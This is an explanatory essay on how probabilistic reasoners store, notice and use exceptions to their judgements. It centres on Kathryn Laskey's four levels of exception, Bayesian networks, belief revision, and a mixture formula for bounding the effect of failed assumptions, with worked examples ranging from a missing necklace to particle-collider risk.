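# Exceptions to probability judgements: how defeaters are stored, noticed and used to revise beliefs

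## Why a probability judgement depends on unstated assumptions

A probability judgement is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly someone believes a statement, given what they know. It rests on assumptions, most of them unstated, and no longer applies when one of them fails. An *exception* is a condition under which a probability judgement, or the rule behind it, does not apply. Once a reasoner has evidence that an exception holds, the exception becomes a *defeater*, information that removes or weakens the support for a conclusion. Researchers in artificial intelligence, philosophy and psychology have asked how a reasoner with limited time and memory should store exceptions, notice them when they occur and revise beliefs afterwards. *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment* (Kathryn Laskey, 1990) sorts exceptions into four levels by how easily a reasoner can bring them to mind.

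### The missing tenth

Suppose someone hears that Tweety is a bird, knows nothing else about Tweety, and believes with probability 0.9 that Tweety can fly. The other 0.1 has to cover every way a bird might fail to fly. The artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky mentioned some of these in a 1982 address, and *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), a note by John McCarthy, records the list: penguins and ostriches, dead birds, birds with a wing in a cast, and exceptions that nobody had thought of yet.

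Laskey, drawing on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, makes the general point that in a rule of the form "given a, b holds with probability p", the remainder 1 − p summarises all the exceptions that the rule leaves unmentioned. One number replaces a list that might have no end, but nobody can recover the list from the number. If the rule is that birds fly with probability 0.9, the remaining 0.1 might be mostly penguins or mostly birds with broken wings.

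Now Tweety turns out to be a turkey. The belief may drop from 0.9 to 0.05, or even to 0, without breaking any law of probability. The reason lies in the definition of *conditional probability*. P(b | a), read "the probability of b given a", is the probability that a and b are both true, divided by the probability that a is true:

P(b | a) = P(a and b) / P(a), provided P(a) is not 0.

If 900 of 1,000 birds fly and 20 of the 1,000 are turkeys, the birds that fly could include all 20 turkeys, none of them, or just one, which would make P(flies | bird, turkey) = 0.05. So P(flies | bird) = 0.9 is compatible with any value of P(flies | bird, turkey) from 0 to 1. It limits the probability for a subgroup only when the subgroup is larger than the 100 birds that do not fly, because then some of its members must fly.

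People routinely apply a group's probability to its subgroups. Grosof, in *Non-Monotonicity in Probabilistic Reasoning*, a paper from the mid-1980s, gives the example of an invented car maker, Neptune, 10% of whose cars break down within their first 1,000 miles. People asked to guess the rate for Neptune's Triton model will commonly say 10% too, although the axioms of probability allow anything from 0 to 100%. If they then learn that the Triton's rate is 5%, they drop the 10% figure and apply 5% to Triton station wagons, then to blue ones, then to blue ones with air conditioning. Each step assumes, often sensibly, that the extra detail makes no difference, but the number alone doesn't show that assumption.

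### Reasoning that new information can overturn

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *defeasible*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, a defeasible argument is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so its conclusion could be false even if its premises are true. John Pollock, in an essay also called *Defeasible Reasoning*, gives the example of someone who has seen a number of swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. If that person learns of a black swan in Australia, they must give up the conclusion but none of the observations behind it. In a valid deduction, anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject a premise. Pollock also counts the everyday step from a high probability to a plain belief as defeasible. He expects his keys to fall when he drops them, because things usually do, but allows that a tornado might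 carry them off.

Exceptions caused trouble for early artificial intelligence because much of it relied on deduction, which is *monotonic*, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Darwiche, in *Modeling and Reasoning with Bayesian Networks*, describes the resulting dilemma, known as the qualification problem. If a programmer writes "birds fly" into a deductive system, adding a flightless bird makes the system inconsistent. Changing the rule to "if a bird is normal, it flies" avoids the inconsistency, but the system then cannot conclude that a particular bird flies, because nothing establishes that the bird is normal. Listing the exceptions does not fully solve the problem, since people know that there are some they have never met and perhaps cannot imagine. Leaving exceptions implicit also has odd results. Pearl, in *Causality* (2009), starts from the plausible premises that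 my neighbour's roof gets wet whenever mine does and that my roof gets wet if I hose it. Taken literally, they imply that hosing my roof also wets my neighbour's.

One remedy was a family of *nonmonotonic* logics. A program using such a logic assumes that a bird is normal until there is evidence to the contrary, then withdraws the assumption and everything that depended on it. The other was to assign a degree of belief to the bird's being normal. In Darwiche's example, someone starts 99% sure that a bird is normal and drops to, say, 20% on learning that its wing is wounded.

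### Networks and small worlds

A *Bayesian network* is a graph that organises degrees of belief about many connected statements. Arrows run from cause to effect, and each variable has a table of probabilities given its direct causes. Darwiche builds one around Drew, a student who expected an A in physics but finds a B in the university's system. Drew's expectation depended on the assumptions that the professor graded Question 3 (Drew had written the answer on the back of a page), that the answer to Question 4 was right, and that nobody made a clerical error. Each assumption is a variable in the network. A clerical error has probability 0.001. Jack, a classmate who knows the material, has a probability of 0.99 of confirming Drew's answer to Question 4 if it is right and 0.20 if it is wrong.

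*Conditioning* means updating by replacing each probability with its probability given the new evidence. Suppose that Drew, having seen the B, thinks it an even chance that the answer to Question 4 was right, and Jack then confirms the answer. The new probability is

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.83,

and suspicion moves towards Question 3.

The missing arrows in a network are assumptions too. Laskey points out that a full probability model of n true-or-false statements needs 2ⁿ numbers, which is more than a million for 20 statements. A network needs far fewer because its builder judges that most variables affect one another only through their neighbours, or not at all. For instance, learning that a turkey is brown should not change anyone's belief about whether it flies.

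Conditioning shifts belief among the possibilities in the network but cannot shift any to a possibility outside it. If the professor had marked the whole class down a grade, no evidence would lead Drew's network to that explanation. The statistician Leonard Savage called such a restricted set of possibilities a *small world*, and Laskey (1991) adopted the term in *Conflict and Surprise* to explain how models fail. A *small-world model* is a probability model over a restricted set of possibilities. It is valid only if its *context assumptions* hold. These are the conditions, taken to be probable, under which someone assessed the model's probabilities. Laskey writes q for these assumptions taken together. The probability that an expert states for x is then P(x | q), though people usually forget the q once the model is in use. Laskey gives examples of when this is dangerous: a diagnostic program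 confidently misdiagnoses a patient whose disease is missing from its model, an interference device puts ghost targets on a radar screen, and unforeseen weather disrupts a navigation system's sensors.

In the bird example, the remaining 0.1 covers turkeys at the rate they occur among the birds the assessor had in mind. If Tweety lives on a poultry farm, 0.9 was wrong from the start, even before anyone finds out what kind of bird Tweety is.

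Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world, and complains that modern Bayesians apply it everywhere. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, holds that people construct small worlds. On his view, an analysis inside one is an argument by analogy that compares the real decision with a gambler's in a pure game of chance, and the analogy may be poor. Laskey (1992), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, assumes that real agents work with simplified models and know their limits, and focuses on how they should search for better models.

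### Contradiction and surprise

A reasoner who uses default rules knows that an assumption is wrong when the rules yield both a statement and its denial, but it may be hard to tell which assumption to blame. Darwiche uses the standard example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Typical Quakers are pacifists and typical Republicans are not. The reasoner has to drop at least one of these defaults for Nixon, but consistency alone gives no reason to keep one over the other.

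Evidence seldom shows so clearly that a probability model is wrong. It contradicts the model outright only if the model gave it a probability of exactly 0. Any other evidence is at most improbable, and improbable things sometimes happen even when the model is correct. A low probability is not in itself a reason for suspicion. Laskey considers a coin weighted to land heads nine times in ten. The most likely sequence of ten tosses is all heads, and its probability is only about 0.35. For a hundred tosses, the most likely sequence has a probability of about 0.00003, so whatever sequence comes up will have been very improbable beforehand, even if the model is exactly right. Drew has the same difficulty with the B on the screen, which could be due to the one-in-a-thousand clerical error that the network includes or to something that the network leaves out.

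### Belief revision and Toulmin's scheme

*Belief revision* studies how a set of accepted statements should change when new information conflicts with it. Suppose Drew accepts that the professor graded every question, that every answer was right, and that if both are true the grade is an A. Drew then learns that the grade is not an A, which contradicts the three beliefs taken together. Dropping any one of them would restore consistency, and logic alone does not determine which to drop. The best-known theory of belief revision is by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Its postulates require a rational revision to accept the new statement, avoid contradiction wherever the new statement itself is consistent, and disturb the old beliefs as little as possible. A reasoner who satisfies the postulates in effect ranks situations by plausibility, which need not involve probabilities,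 and then considers only the most plausible ones in which the new statement is true.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin studied how arguments are laid out before any exception has come up. His scheme has six parts, which Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, explains with Toulmin's own example. The *claim* is that Harry is a British subject. The *grounds* are that Harry was born in Bermuda. The *warrant*, which licenses the step from grounds to claim, is the general rule that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Its *backing* is the law on the nationality of people born in British colonies. The *qualifier*, here "presumably", gives the strength of the conclusion. The *rebuttal* consists of exceptions, such as that Harry's parents were aliens or that he has become an American. Toulmin kept "his parents were not aliens" out of the grounds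 because birth in Bermuda creates the presumption, whereas the fact about the parents only rules out one exception to it. Toulmin's rebuttal differs from what Pollock calls a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the conclusion itself false. Bex and Prakken, in *Toulmin Argumentation Logic*, find Toulmin's original book ambiguous on whether a rebuttal licenses the opposite conclusion. His later textbook suggests a weaker reading, in which the rebuttal makes the warrant inapplicable and leaves Harry's nationality undecided.

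### From Toulmin to Laskey

The word "defeasible" came into philosophy from the law. In the late 1940s the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied it to claims, such as that a contract exists, which special circumstances can defeat even when the standard definition is met. Roderick Chisholm brought the term into the theory of knowledge in 1957. Toulmin published his scheme in 1958 and acknowledged Hart as a predecessor. From 1967 Pollock developed a theory of defeaters that distinguishes reasons to reject a conclusion from reasons to doubt the inference behind it.

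Computer scientists then arrived at the same idea without knowing the philosophers' work. In 1980 Raymond Reiter published default logic, whose rules permit a conclusion as long as it is consistent with everything else one knows, and McCarthy published a rival system in the same year, as did Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle. Pollock thought these systems mathematically sophisticated and epistemologically naive, because they left out kinds of defeasible reasoning that people actually use. (He was a competitor, and admits that his account is probably biased.)

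Probability had been out of favour in artificial intelligence, and Pearl did the most to bring it back, with a series of papers and then a book in 1988. He observed that many of the puzzles requiring special methods in logic do not arise in probability theory, where beliefs routinely rise and fall with new evidence. Most later work took the Bayesian network as given and looked for faster ways to compute with it.

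In *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions*, Marvin Cohen (1986) objected that a purely probabilistic system never learns about its own assumptions from applying them. Two lines of evidence can conflict because of noise, which averaging will reduce, or because an assumption is false, which makes the average meaningless. Cohen's system for interpreting aerial photographs tracked its assumptions so that it could revise doubtful ones before combining the evidence.

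Laskey, who worked with Cohen, credits him with bringing Toulmin's term "rebuttal" into this setting. Cohen had measured uncertainty with belief functions, an alternative to ordinary probabilities. Laskey's 1990 paper used Bayesian networks instead. It proposed a program that would build them from arguments in Toulmin's form, with a conditional probability as the qualifier and the most salient exceptions as rebuttals. The design was preliminary, and its only extended example is an imaginary robot that suspects the maid of taking a missing necklace. The 1991 paper addressed how to detect that a model's assumptions have failed without first building a better model.

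## The four levels of exception

Laskey's 1990 design, the Probabilistic Reasoning Environment, is for a program that can trace a probability such as 0.9 back to the exceptions behind it. The four levels of exception differ in how much work this takes.

### From schema to network

Laskey divides the program's knowledge into three layers. The deepest layer consists of *schemas*, each of which stores knowledge about a kind of situation, such as theft, and points to related schemas. The middle layer consists of arguments, each a record with six slots. The top layer is a Bayesian network, which the program builds from the arguments and uses to calculate probabilities.

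The program begins an argument by activating a schema. This schema is related to the grounds if the program is working out what follows from an observation, or to the claim if it is searching for support for a hypothesis. The schema may activate others, and the program works through the problem in more detail than the finished network will show. It then summarises the result in a single record and discards the intermediate steps, which would take too many resources to keep. The record includes pointers so the program can find the relevant knowledge again.

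The slots take their names from Toulmin. His warrants and backings are statements that someone could make to defend an argument, but in Laskey's program they are pointers. The warrant slot points to the schema that produced the argument, and the optional backing slot points to a causal model of why the grounds and the claim are connected. The rebuttal slot lists a few salient exceptions. The program needs only the grounds, claim and qualifier slots to build a network. These contain the evidence, the conclusion and the strength of the link between them. It uses the warrant, backing and rebuttals later to check and repair the network.

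People often argue from effect to cause, for example from a missing necklace to a thief, but the arrows in the network run from cause to effect. The program therefore tags each proposition in the grounds and the claim as a cause or an effect, and uses the tags to set the arrow's direction. An argument with m causes and k effects can require 2ᵐ⁺ᵏ probabilities, or 32 for three causes and two effects. Laskey mentions a common shortcut, the "noisy-or", which assumes that each cause has its own independent chance of producing the effect and so requires only about one probability per cause.

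The number in the qualifier slot comes from how strongly the program activated the schema. For an argument from cause to effect, Laskey suggests treating this strength as P(effect | cause), or as something that rises and falls with it. For an argument from effect to cause, she follows the computer scientist David Heckerman and uses a *likelihood ratio*:

LR = P(effect | cause) / P(effect | no cause).

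A ratio of 20 means that the effect is 20 times as probable with the cause as without it. Once the effect is observed, multiplying the odds of the cause by this ratio gives the new odds. Using this rule would require schemas whose activation strengths behave like probabilities, and the paper does not explain how to design them.

### The missing necklace

Laskey imagines the program inside a humanlike robot called Prescilla, who discovers one morning that her favourite necklace is missing. This activates a schema about missing things, which supplies two explanations: either Prescilla misplaced the necklace or someone took it. She rarely misplaces things, so she does not pursue that explanation. She searches her memory for people who were in the room and had a motive, and recalls that the maid cleaned the house the day before. She then activates a schema about maids stealing things and builds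 this record:

| Slot | Contents |
|---|---|
| Grounds | The necklace is missing (effect) |
| Claim | The maid took it (cause) |
| Qualifier | 0.75, printed as a likelihood ratio |
| Warrant | Pointer to the schema about maids stealing |
| Backing | Pointers to the schemas about missing things and about theft |
| Rebuttals | Someone else took it; Prescilla misplaced it |

The 0.75 can't be right. The paper gives it as P(missing | maid took it) divided by P(missing | maid did not take it). If the maid took the necklace, it is certainly missing, so the numerator is 1 and the denominator would have to be 1.33, which is more than any probability can be. Even with a smaller numerator, a ratio below 1 would mean that the necklace was more likely to go missing if the maid was innocent. Its disappearance would then lower a prior suspicion of theft from 10% to about 8%. Laskey may have meant that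 the probability of theft, given that the necklace is missing, is 0.75, which would suit the story, but the text also calls the number a likelihood ratio. Nothing later in the example depends on the number.

Prescilla uses this record to draw an arrow from "maid took necklace" to "necklace missing". She also needs a prior probability that the maid took it, so she builds a second argument, which adds an arrow from "maid is dishonest" to "maid took necklace". She assesses the probability of dishonesty directly.

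Prescilla then tells a co-worker that she thinks the maid stole the necklace. The co-worker employs the same maid, has known her for years, and says she is honest. Prescilla builds another record, with this testimony as the grounds and the maid's honesty as the claim. She notices that the evidence now conflicts sharply, so she decides to revise her model. She is still confident that she does not misplace things, so she considers only the rebuttal that someone else took the necklace. She searches for other suspects, remembers that the children were playing in the room the day before, and adds a branch for them to the network.

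The paper gives no more numbers, but an invented example shows what the second search adds. Suppose the chance that the maid would take the necklace that day was 2%, and the chance that it would go missing if she didn't was 1%. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.01 = 100, and the disappearance raises the probability that she took it from 0.02 to 0.67. If the co-worker is three times as likely to vouch for an innocent maid as for a guilty one, the testimony lowers that probability to 0.40. So far Prescilla has only been conditioning. Now suppose that on days when the children play in the room, the necklace has a 10% chance of going missing without the maid's help. The likelihood ratio drops from 100 to 10, and the probability that she took it falls to 0.06.

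The testimony prompted the search, but the fact about the children did more to clear the maid, and it was already in Prescilla's memory. Her 1% was an average over days with and without children in the room. It may have been a good average, but it stopped applying once she remembered that children had been in the room that day.

### Explicit, implicit, background and embedded

Laskey sorts exceptions by what the program would have to do to find them.

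An *explicit exception* is listed in the rebuttal slot, so the program only has to read the slot. An *implicit exception* came up while the program was building the argument, but the program left it off the list. The program regenerates it by reactivating the schema the warrant points to. A *background exception* did not come up, but the program could find it by activating the backing and searching its knowledge further. An *embedded exception* is not in the knowledge base, even implicitly, so searching there will not find it.

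Laskey's tiers are a compromise between listing every exception, which would take too much work, and listing none, which would leave the program unable to explain unexpected results. She accepts that the program will sometimes miss implicit and background exceptions because it was not checking for them, and notes that people do the same.

| Level | How the program reaches it | Example | Source of the placement |
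|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Reads the rebuttal slot | Someone else took the necklace; Prescilla misplaced it | Laskey |
| Implicit | Reactivates the schema behind the warrant | The maid put the necklace in another drawer while tidying | Added illustration |
| Background | Activates the backing | The clasp broke and the necklace fell behind the bed | Added illustration |
| Embedded | Has no way to reach it | Prescilla lent the necklace to a friend, and a fault erased the memory | Added illustration |

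The added examples depend on guesses about Prescilla's schemas. Tidying is an implicit exception only if it came from the schema about maids. The erased memory is an embedded exception only if Prescilla has no schema for faults in her own memory.

The children are harder to place. "Someone else took it" covers them, so in one sense they were an explicit exception from the start. But the rebuttal slot does not mention children, and Prescilla has to search her memory to find them. If she thought of them during her first search and dropped them for lack of a motive, they were an implicit exception. If she didn't think of them then, they were a background exception. Laskey doesn't say which. A broad exception can therefore be explicit while the specific cases it covers lie at deeper levels.

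This casts doubt on Laskey's statement that the program will discover explicit exceptions immediately if they occur. Prescilla had listed the possibility of another culprit and had the relevant fact about the children in memory, yet she did not connect them until the co-worker spoke up. Reading a rebuttal from a list is easy, but checking whether it is true can take a lot of work. Laskey allows for this in the 1991 paper, noting that a system may lack the resources to check its rebuttals routinely and that information about some of them may be hard to obtain.

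### Where the boundaries move

The same exception can change level, because the levels depend on access and not on content. A robot that has once found a necklace behind the bed may list that possibility next time. If Prescilla sees her friend wearing the necklace, she can then consider that it was lent. Once she has added the children to the network, they are no longer an exception, because the network has probabilities for them. Laskey recognises this, and describes embedded exceptions as not in the knowledge base, "at least not currently".

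An exception's level depends on the reasoner and the time, so nobody can permanently sort the exceptions to a rule into levels. The level also does not indicate how probable the exception is or how much damage it would do. The rebuttal slot might contain a familiar possibility that hardly ever occurs, while a common one remains embedded because the designers never thought of it.

The implicit level also depends on the program getting the same exceptions when it reactivates a schema, which is not guaranteed. Laskey models the schemas on human memory, which she describes as indexed so that people retrieve experiences in contexts where they are likely to be useful. A schema reactivated in a new context, or after the program has learned something, might therefore produce different exceptions. Since the program discarded its original working, it cannot check which exceptions are missing.

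The line between background and embedded exceptions is the least clear of the three, because the definition puts no limit on "further search". For a program that stops searching after a minute, an exception that takes an hour to find is effectively embedded. Even without a time limit, searching may not settle the question. If the knowledge base is as expressive as first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", a systematic search will eventually find a proof of anything that follows from it. But no general method can determine, for every search that has not yet succeeded, whether it ever will.

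A designer could make the boundary definite by setting a search limit and counting as background any exception the program can find within it. An unsuccessful search would still not show what the program should do next, because finding a background exception takes a longer or better search, whereas finding an embedded one takes new information or a concept the program does not yet have.

### What makes something an exception

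Laskey takes it for granted that the things the program is looking for are exceptions. Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz (2024), in *Know your exceptions*, ask what makes them so. They start from a mismatch between a generalisation and an individual that it ought to cover, and distinguish three explanations:

- In a *counter-example*, the generalisation is false. Someone believes that people can reach a school only by bus or train, and Bob arrives by car.
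- In an *error*, the information about the individual is wrong. Every student has a unique card number, but the register gives Alice someone else's.
- In an *exception*, both are correct. Students have no salary, but Eve is a PhD student with a bursary.

The co-worker's testimony could mean that Prescilla's general beliefs about maids are wrong, or that they are reasonable and this case is an exception. The co-worker might also be mistaken about this maid. Laskey's levels help only if the case is an exception. A program that always responded to conflict by looking for exceptions could search every level when it should be correcting its schema about maids.

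The distinction needs some adjustment for probabilities, because a single case rarely refutes them. For example, one honest maid does not refute the belief that maids occasionally steal. It takes a series of cases to show that the stated rate is wrong, and a program that treats each one as an exception will never detect the error.

Sacco and colleagues also point out that something is an exception only relative to a generalisation. Penguins are exceptions to "birds fly", and cuckoos, which do fly, are exceptions to "birds build nests". Laskey's design fits this point because it attaches rebuttals to individual arguments, so a fact can be an exception to one argument in the network and irrelevant to another.

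The same paper identifies four kinds of knowledge that admit exceptions: incomplete, uncertain, vague, and deliberately simplified. Simplified knowledge resembles Laskey's explicit and implicit levels, since the reasoner knows about the exceptions and leaves them out of the rule for convenience. Incomplete knowledge resembles the embedded level. Vagueness has no obvious place in Laskey's scheme. If one of the children borrowed the necklace for a dressing-up game, Prescilla could know every detail of the game and still be unsure whether the child "took" it, so a deeper search would not help.

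Sacco and colleagues use "explicit" and "implicit" differently, to describe whether a logic labels individuals as exceptional. In McCarthy's system, circumscription, the reasoner assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. If Chilly is a bird that does not fly, the reasoner must class Chilly as abnormal, which makes Chilly an explicit exception. In Reiter's default logic, the rule that birds fly does not apply to Chilly, but no label records this, so the exception is implicit. Neither system requires anyone to have listed Chilly's condition in advance or to know what it is. Under Laskey's classification, the reason Chilly cannot fly might still be embedded.

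Their analysis also includes a dilemma from the philosophy of science that resembles the qualification problem. A strict law that lists its exceptions is probably false, because a single omission refutes it. But a law such as "birds fly unless something interferes" may be trivially true, because "something interferes" could cover every case in which a bird doesn't fly.

In 1991 Laskey proposed a catch-all rebuttal, "ceteris non paribus" (other things not being equal), for the possibility that a set of probabilities does not apply for some unspecified reason. Attaching a probability to the catch-all makes it testable. If someone claims that a rule holds unless something interferes, and that this happens about one time in fifty, experience can show that they are wrong. When evidence makes the catch-all probable enough, the program can start to model the circumstances in detail. The catch-all's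 probability can allow even for embedded exceptions, though it does not identify them.

### Later systems

The 1990 paper offered a preliminary design. Laskey intended the program to be buildable, but did not report a working version or measure how often it would recover a missed exception or how much effort the tiers would save. The argument for several levels is plausible, and it rests on the necklace story and an analogy with human memory.

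Laskey did not develop the four levels in the papers that followed. The 1991 paper kept the rebuttals but dropped the other levels. In the 1992 paper, Laskey studied an agent that compares its current model with one alternative at a time. That paper dealt with whole models, not exceptions to individual arguments.

Assembling networks from stored pieces was the part of the design that lasted. *Network Fragments* (Laskey and Mahoney, 1997) applied it to military intelligence. In its example, an analyst receives a report of a radar signal typical of a certain type of missile battery. The signal might come from a unit the analyst already knows about, from a unit that has moved since an earlier report, or from a new one. The number of units varies from case to case, so a fixed network would not work. A *network fragment* is a small group of variables, such as a battery's activity and how long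 it will stay in one place, with the probabilities that connect them. The program copies the relevant fragments, fills in the particular unit and time, and joins them. Laskey and Mahoney implemented a simplified version in a system called PRIDE and built a library of fragments for it, which is more than the 1990 design had achieved.

Fragments can deal with exceptions that somebody has written down. A fragment may apply only under a certain hypothesis, such as that the unit is a missile battery. Probabilities for a more specific situation can also override a default, so a fragment about turkeys could override one about birds. Combined fragments keep pointers to their components, much as the 1990 records had pointers to schemas, but the program uses them to calculate probabilities and extend the model, not to look for exceptions. *SPOOK* (1999), which presents a competing system, compares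 fragments to macros, the snippets that a programmer's tools paste into a program before compiling it, and criticizes the finished network for having no structure of its own.

Mahoney and Laskey (1998), in *Constructing Situation Specific Belief Networks*, gave a procedure for building a minimal network to answer a particular question. They wanted the system to consider entities that a report doesn't mention, so a reported missile site might lead it to hypothesise other sites in the same battalion, a command post, and something the site defends. This resembles a search for background exceptions. Their guarantee that the system can answer any question requires, among other things, that every variable outside the context has probabilities in at least one fragment for each context. The guarantee doesn't protect against what the knowledge base leaves out.

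These fragments grew into *multi-entity Bayesian networks*, which combine Bayesian networks with first-order logic. *Of Starships and Klingons* (Laskey and da Costa, 2005) explains them with a *Star Trek* example in which the crew of the *Enterprise* must judge the danger from nearby ships. Each fragment can have *context nodes*, conditions that must be true for its probabilities to apply. If nothing in the situation satisfies them, the program uses a default distribution.

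A context node specifies when a probability applies, not when it fails as a rebuttal does. It can only test conditions the modeller thought to include, and in the published examples these mostly concern types and locations. For instance, a fragment in *Human-aided Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks Learning from Relational Data* (2018) estimates the threat level in a region from the types of vehicle detected there. Its context nodes require a vehicle, a region and a time, with the vehicle in the region at that time. These conditions would all still hold if a faulty sensor misidentified the vehicle.

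The *Star Trek* model also has a catch-all category, "Unknown", for species it does not represent individually. Encounters with an unfamiliar species can supply data about how dangerous its ships are. The category allows for a ship operated by an unforeseen species, but it does not help if the danger comes from something other than a ship.

Laskey (2006; see also Laskey 2008) proved that the MEBN language can express a probability distribution over the interpretations of any consistent first-order theory with finitely many axioms. Such a language can represent a very wide range of exceptions once someone has thought of them. The 2006 report also cites a 1986 result by Oakes, which implies that every probabilistic theory, however expressive, makes predictions that some infinite sequences of observations would falsify.

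## How far a failed assumption can move a probability

A reasoner who cannot list every exception can still work out how much difference an unlisted one could make. Laskey gives a formula for this in the 1991 paper.

### The mixture formula

Laskey supposes that the context assumptions q probably hold, so that P(q) = 1 − ε, where ε (epsilon) is small. A statement x can be true when q holds or when q fails, so its probability is the sum of two parts:

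P(x) = P(x | q) P(q) + P(x | not q) P(not q).

Here P(x | q) is the model's own figure, written Pₐ(x). Let Pₒ(x) stand for P(x | not q), the figure from a second, unknown model for the cases in which the assumptions fail. Then

P(x) = (1 − ε) Pₐ(x) + ε Pₒ(x).

This is a *mixture*, a weighted average of two models. Laskey assumes that the expert would arrive at P, and trust it more than Pₐ, after assessing the wider range of possibilities, but not that the expert already has P in mind.

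Nobody has assessed ε or Pₒ, but Pₒ(x) must lie between 0 and 1, so P(x) cannot differ from Pₐ(x) by more than ε. If the model's figure, Pₐ(x), is 0.95 and ε is 0.01, P(x) is between 0.9405 and 0.9505. Before any evidence arrives, a small chance of failure therefore changes a figure like 0.95 very little.

### Why a small ε can grow

Suppose the reasoner now observes evidence e and wants the probability of some target statement t. By the definition of conditional probability,

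P(t | e) = [(1 − ε) Pₐ(t and e) + ε Pₒ(t and e)] / [(1 − ε) Pₐ(e) + ε Pₒ(e)].

Writing Pₐ(t and e) as Pₐ(t | e) Pₐ(e), and doing the same for Pₒ, turns this back into a mixture:

P(t | e) = (1 − ε\*) Pₐ(t | e) + ε\* Pₒ(t | e),

where ε\* = ε Pₒ(e) / [(1 − ε) Pₐ(e) + ε Pₒ(e)].

The new weight ε\* is the probability that the assumptions have failed, given the evidence. It is easier to follow as odds:

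ε\* / (1 − ε\*) = [ε / (1 − ε)] × [Pₒ(e) / Pₐ(e)].

The evidence multiplies the odds of failure by Pₒ(e) / Pₐ(e), which has no upper limit. So as long as ε is not 0, some evidence could make failure probable, however small ε is.

A hypothetical program diagnoses lung disease. Its assumptions fail for 1 patient in 100, mostly because the patient has a disease the program does not cover. One patient's combination of test results has a probability of 0.001 if the assumptions hold and 0.2 if they fail. Given these results, the program assigns pneumonia a probability of 0.95.

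Out of 100,000 patients, the assumptions hold for 99,000, and 99 of those have these results. The assumptions fail for the other 1,000, and 200 of those have them. So among the 299 patients with these results, the assumptions fail for 200, and ε\* is about 0.67. The probability of pneumonia is

0.33 × 0.95 + 0.67 × Pₒ(pneumonia | results).

This comes to about 0.31 if none of the 200 has pneumonia and about 0.98 if all of them do. The program's answer of 0.95 is compatible with any value between these.

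The doctor can't tell this from the 0.95, because conditioning divides by Pₐ(e), which makes the probabilities of the competing diagnoses add up to 1 whether the test results were common or very rare. The 0.001 wouldn't be enough by itself either, because ε\* would have stayed at 0.01 if the results had been just as rare among the other 1,000 patients.

Several small surprises can raise the probability of failure as much as one big surprise. Suppose a patient has ten findings, each twice as probable if the assumptions fail as if they hold, and independent of one another in either case. Together they multiply the odds of failure by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises ε\* from 0.01 to 0.91.

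Doubt does not grow on average, though, because the average value of ε\*, weighted by the probability of each possible piece of evidence, is exactly ε. If ε is 0.01, the chance that the next set of results will raise ε\* to 0.67 or more is therefore at most about 1.5%. A program could have an excellent overall record and still be badly wrong about most of the patients with one unusual set of results.

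The odds formula requires Pₒ(e), but the expert left Pₒ out to avoid the work of building it. Laskey instead uses an easy-to-build straw model in place of Pₒ.

### Many safe assumptions

The symbol q stands for all the context assumptions together, and a model may have dozens. If there are twenty, each with probability 0.99 and independent of the others, the probability that all of them hold is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. So ε is about 0.18, although each assumption looks safe on its own. With 69 such assumptions, the probability that at least one fails is about one half. To keep ε at 0.01 with twenty assumptions, each would need a probability of about 0.9995.

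Whether or not the twenty assumptions are independent, the probability that they all hold is between 0.80 and 0.99. It is lowest if no two can fail together, because their chances of failure then add up to 20 × 0.01 = 0.20. It is highest if they only ever fail together, because the chance of any failure is then 0.01.

In the pneumonia example, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.18 raises ε\* to about 0.98. The probability of pneumonia could then be anything from 0.02 to nearly 1. This assumes that the test results are still 200 times as probable when something has failed as when nothing has. In practice, some failures will hardly affect the diagnosis, and Pₒ averages over all failures, including these.

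### Very small probabilities

A shift of 0.01 hardly matters to a probability of 0.95, but it would make a probability of one in a billion about ten million times larger. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) apply the mixture formula to scientific reports on possible catastrophes. They point out that such a report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe (X) given that the report's argument is sound (A).

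In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe will happen. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

which is a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds formula would make it about 99.9% probable that the argument had been flawed.

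Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people worried that it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. An influential 1999 analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. It relied on evidence that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without visibly destroying stars. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the analysis. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

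In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the safety case. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival would look the same to them even if such disasters were common. After correcting for this, they put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the 1999 figure. The episode supports the claim that expert arguments contain unnoticed flaws, but it also shows that a safety argument can be flawed even when the danger is negligible.

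Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN could cause a disaster by creating black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists had published no probability for such a disaster, though Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main analysis, mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. A number that small has no practical effect in the mixture formula, because effectively all the risk comes from ε Pₒ(X).

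Ord and colleagues worked out how small that product would have to be. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the product must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 is seriously flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and wanted more analysis before the collider ran.

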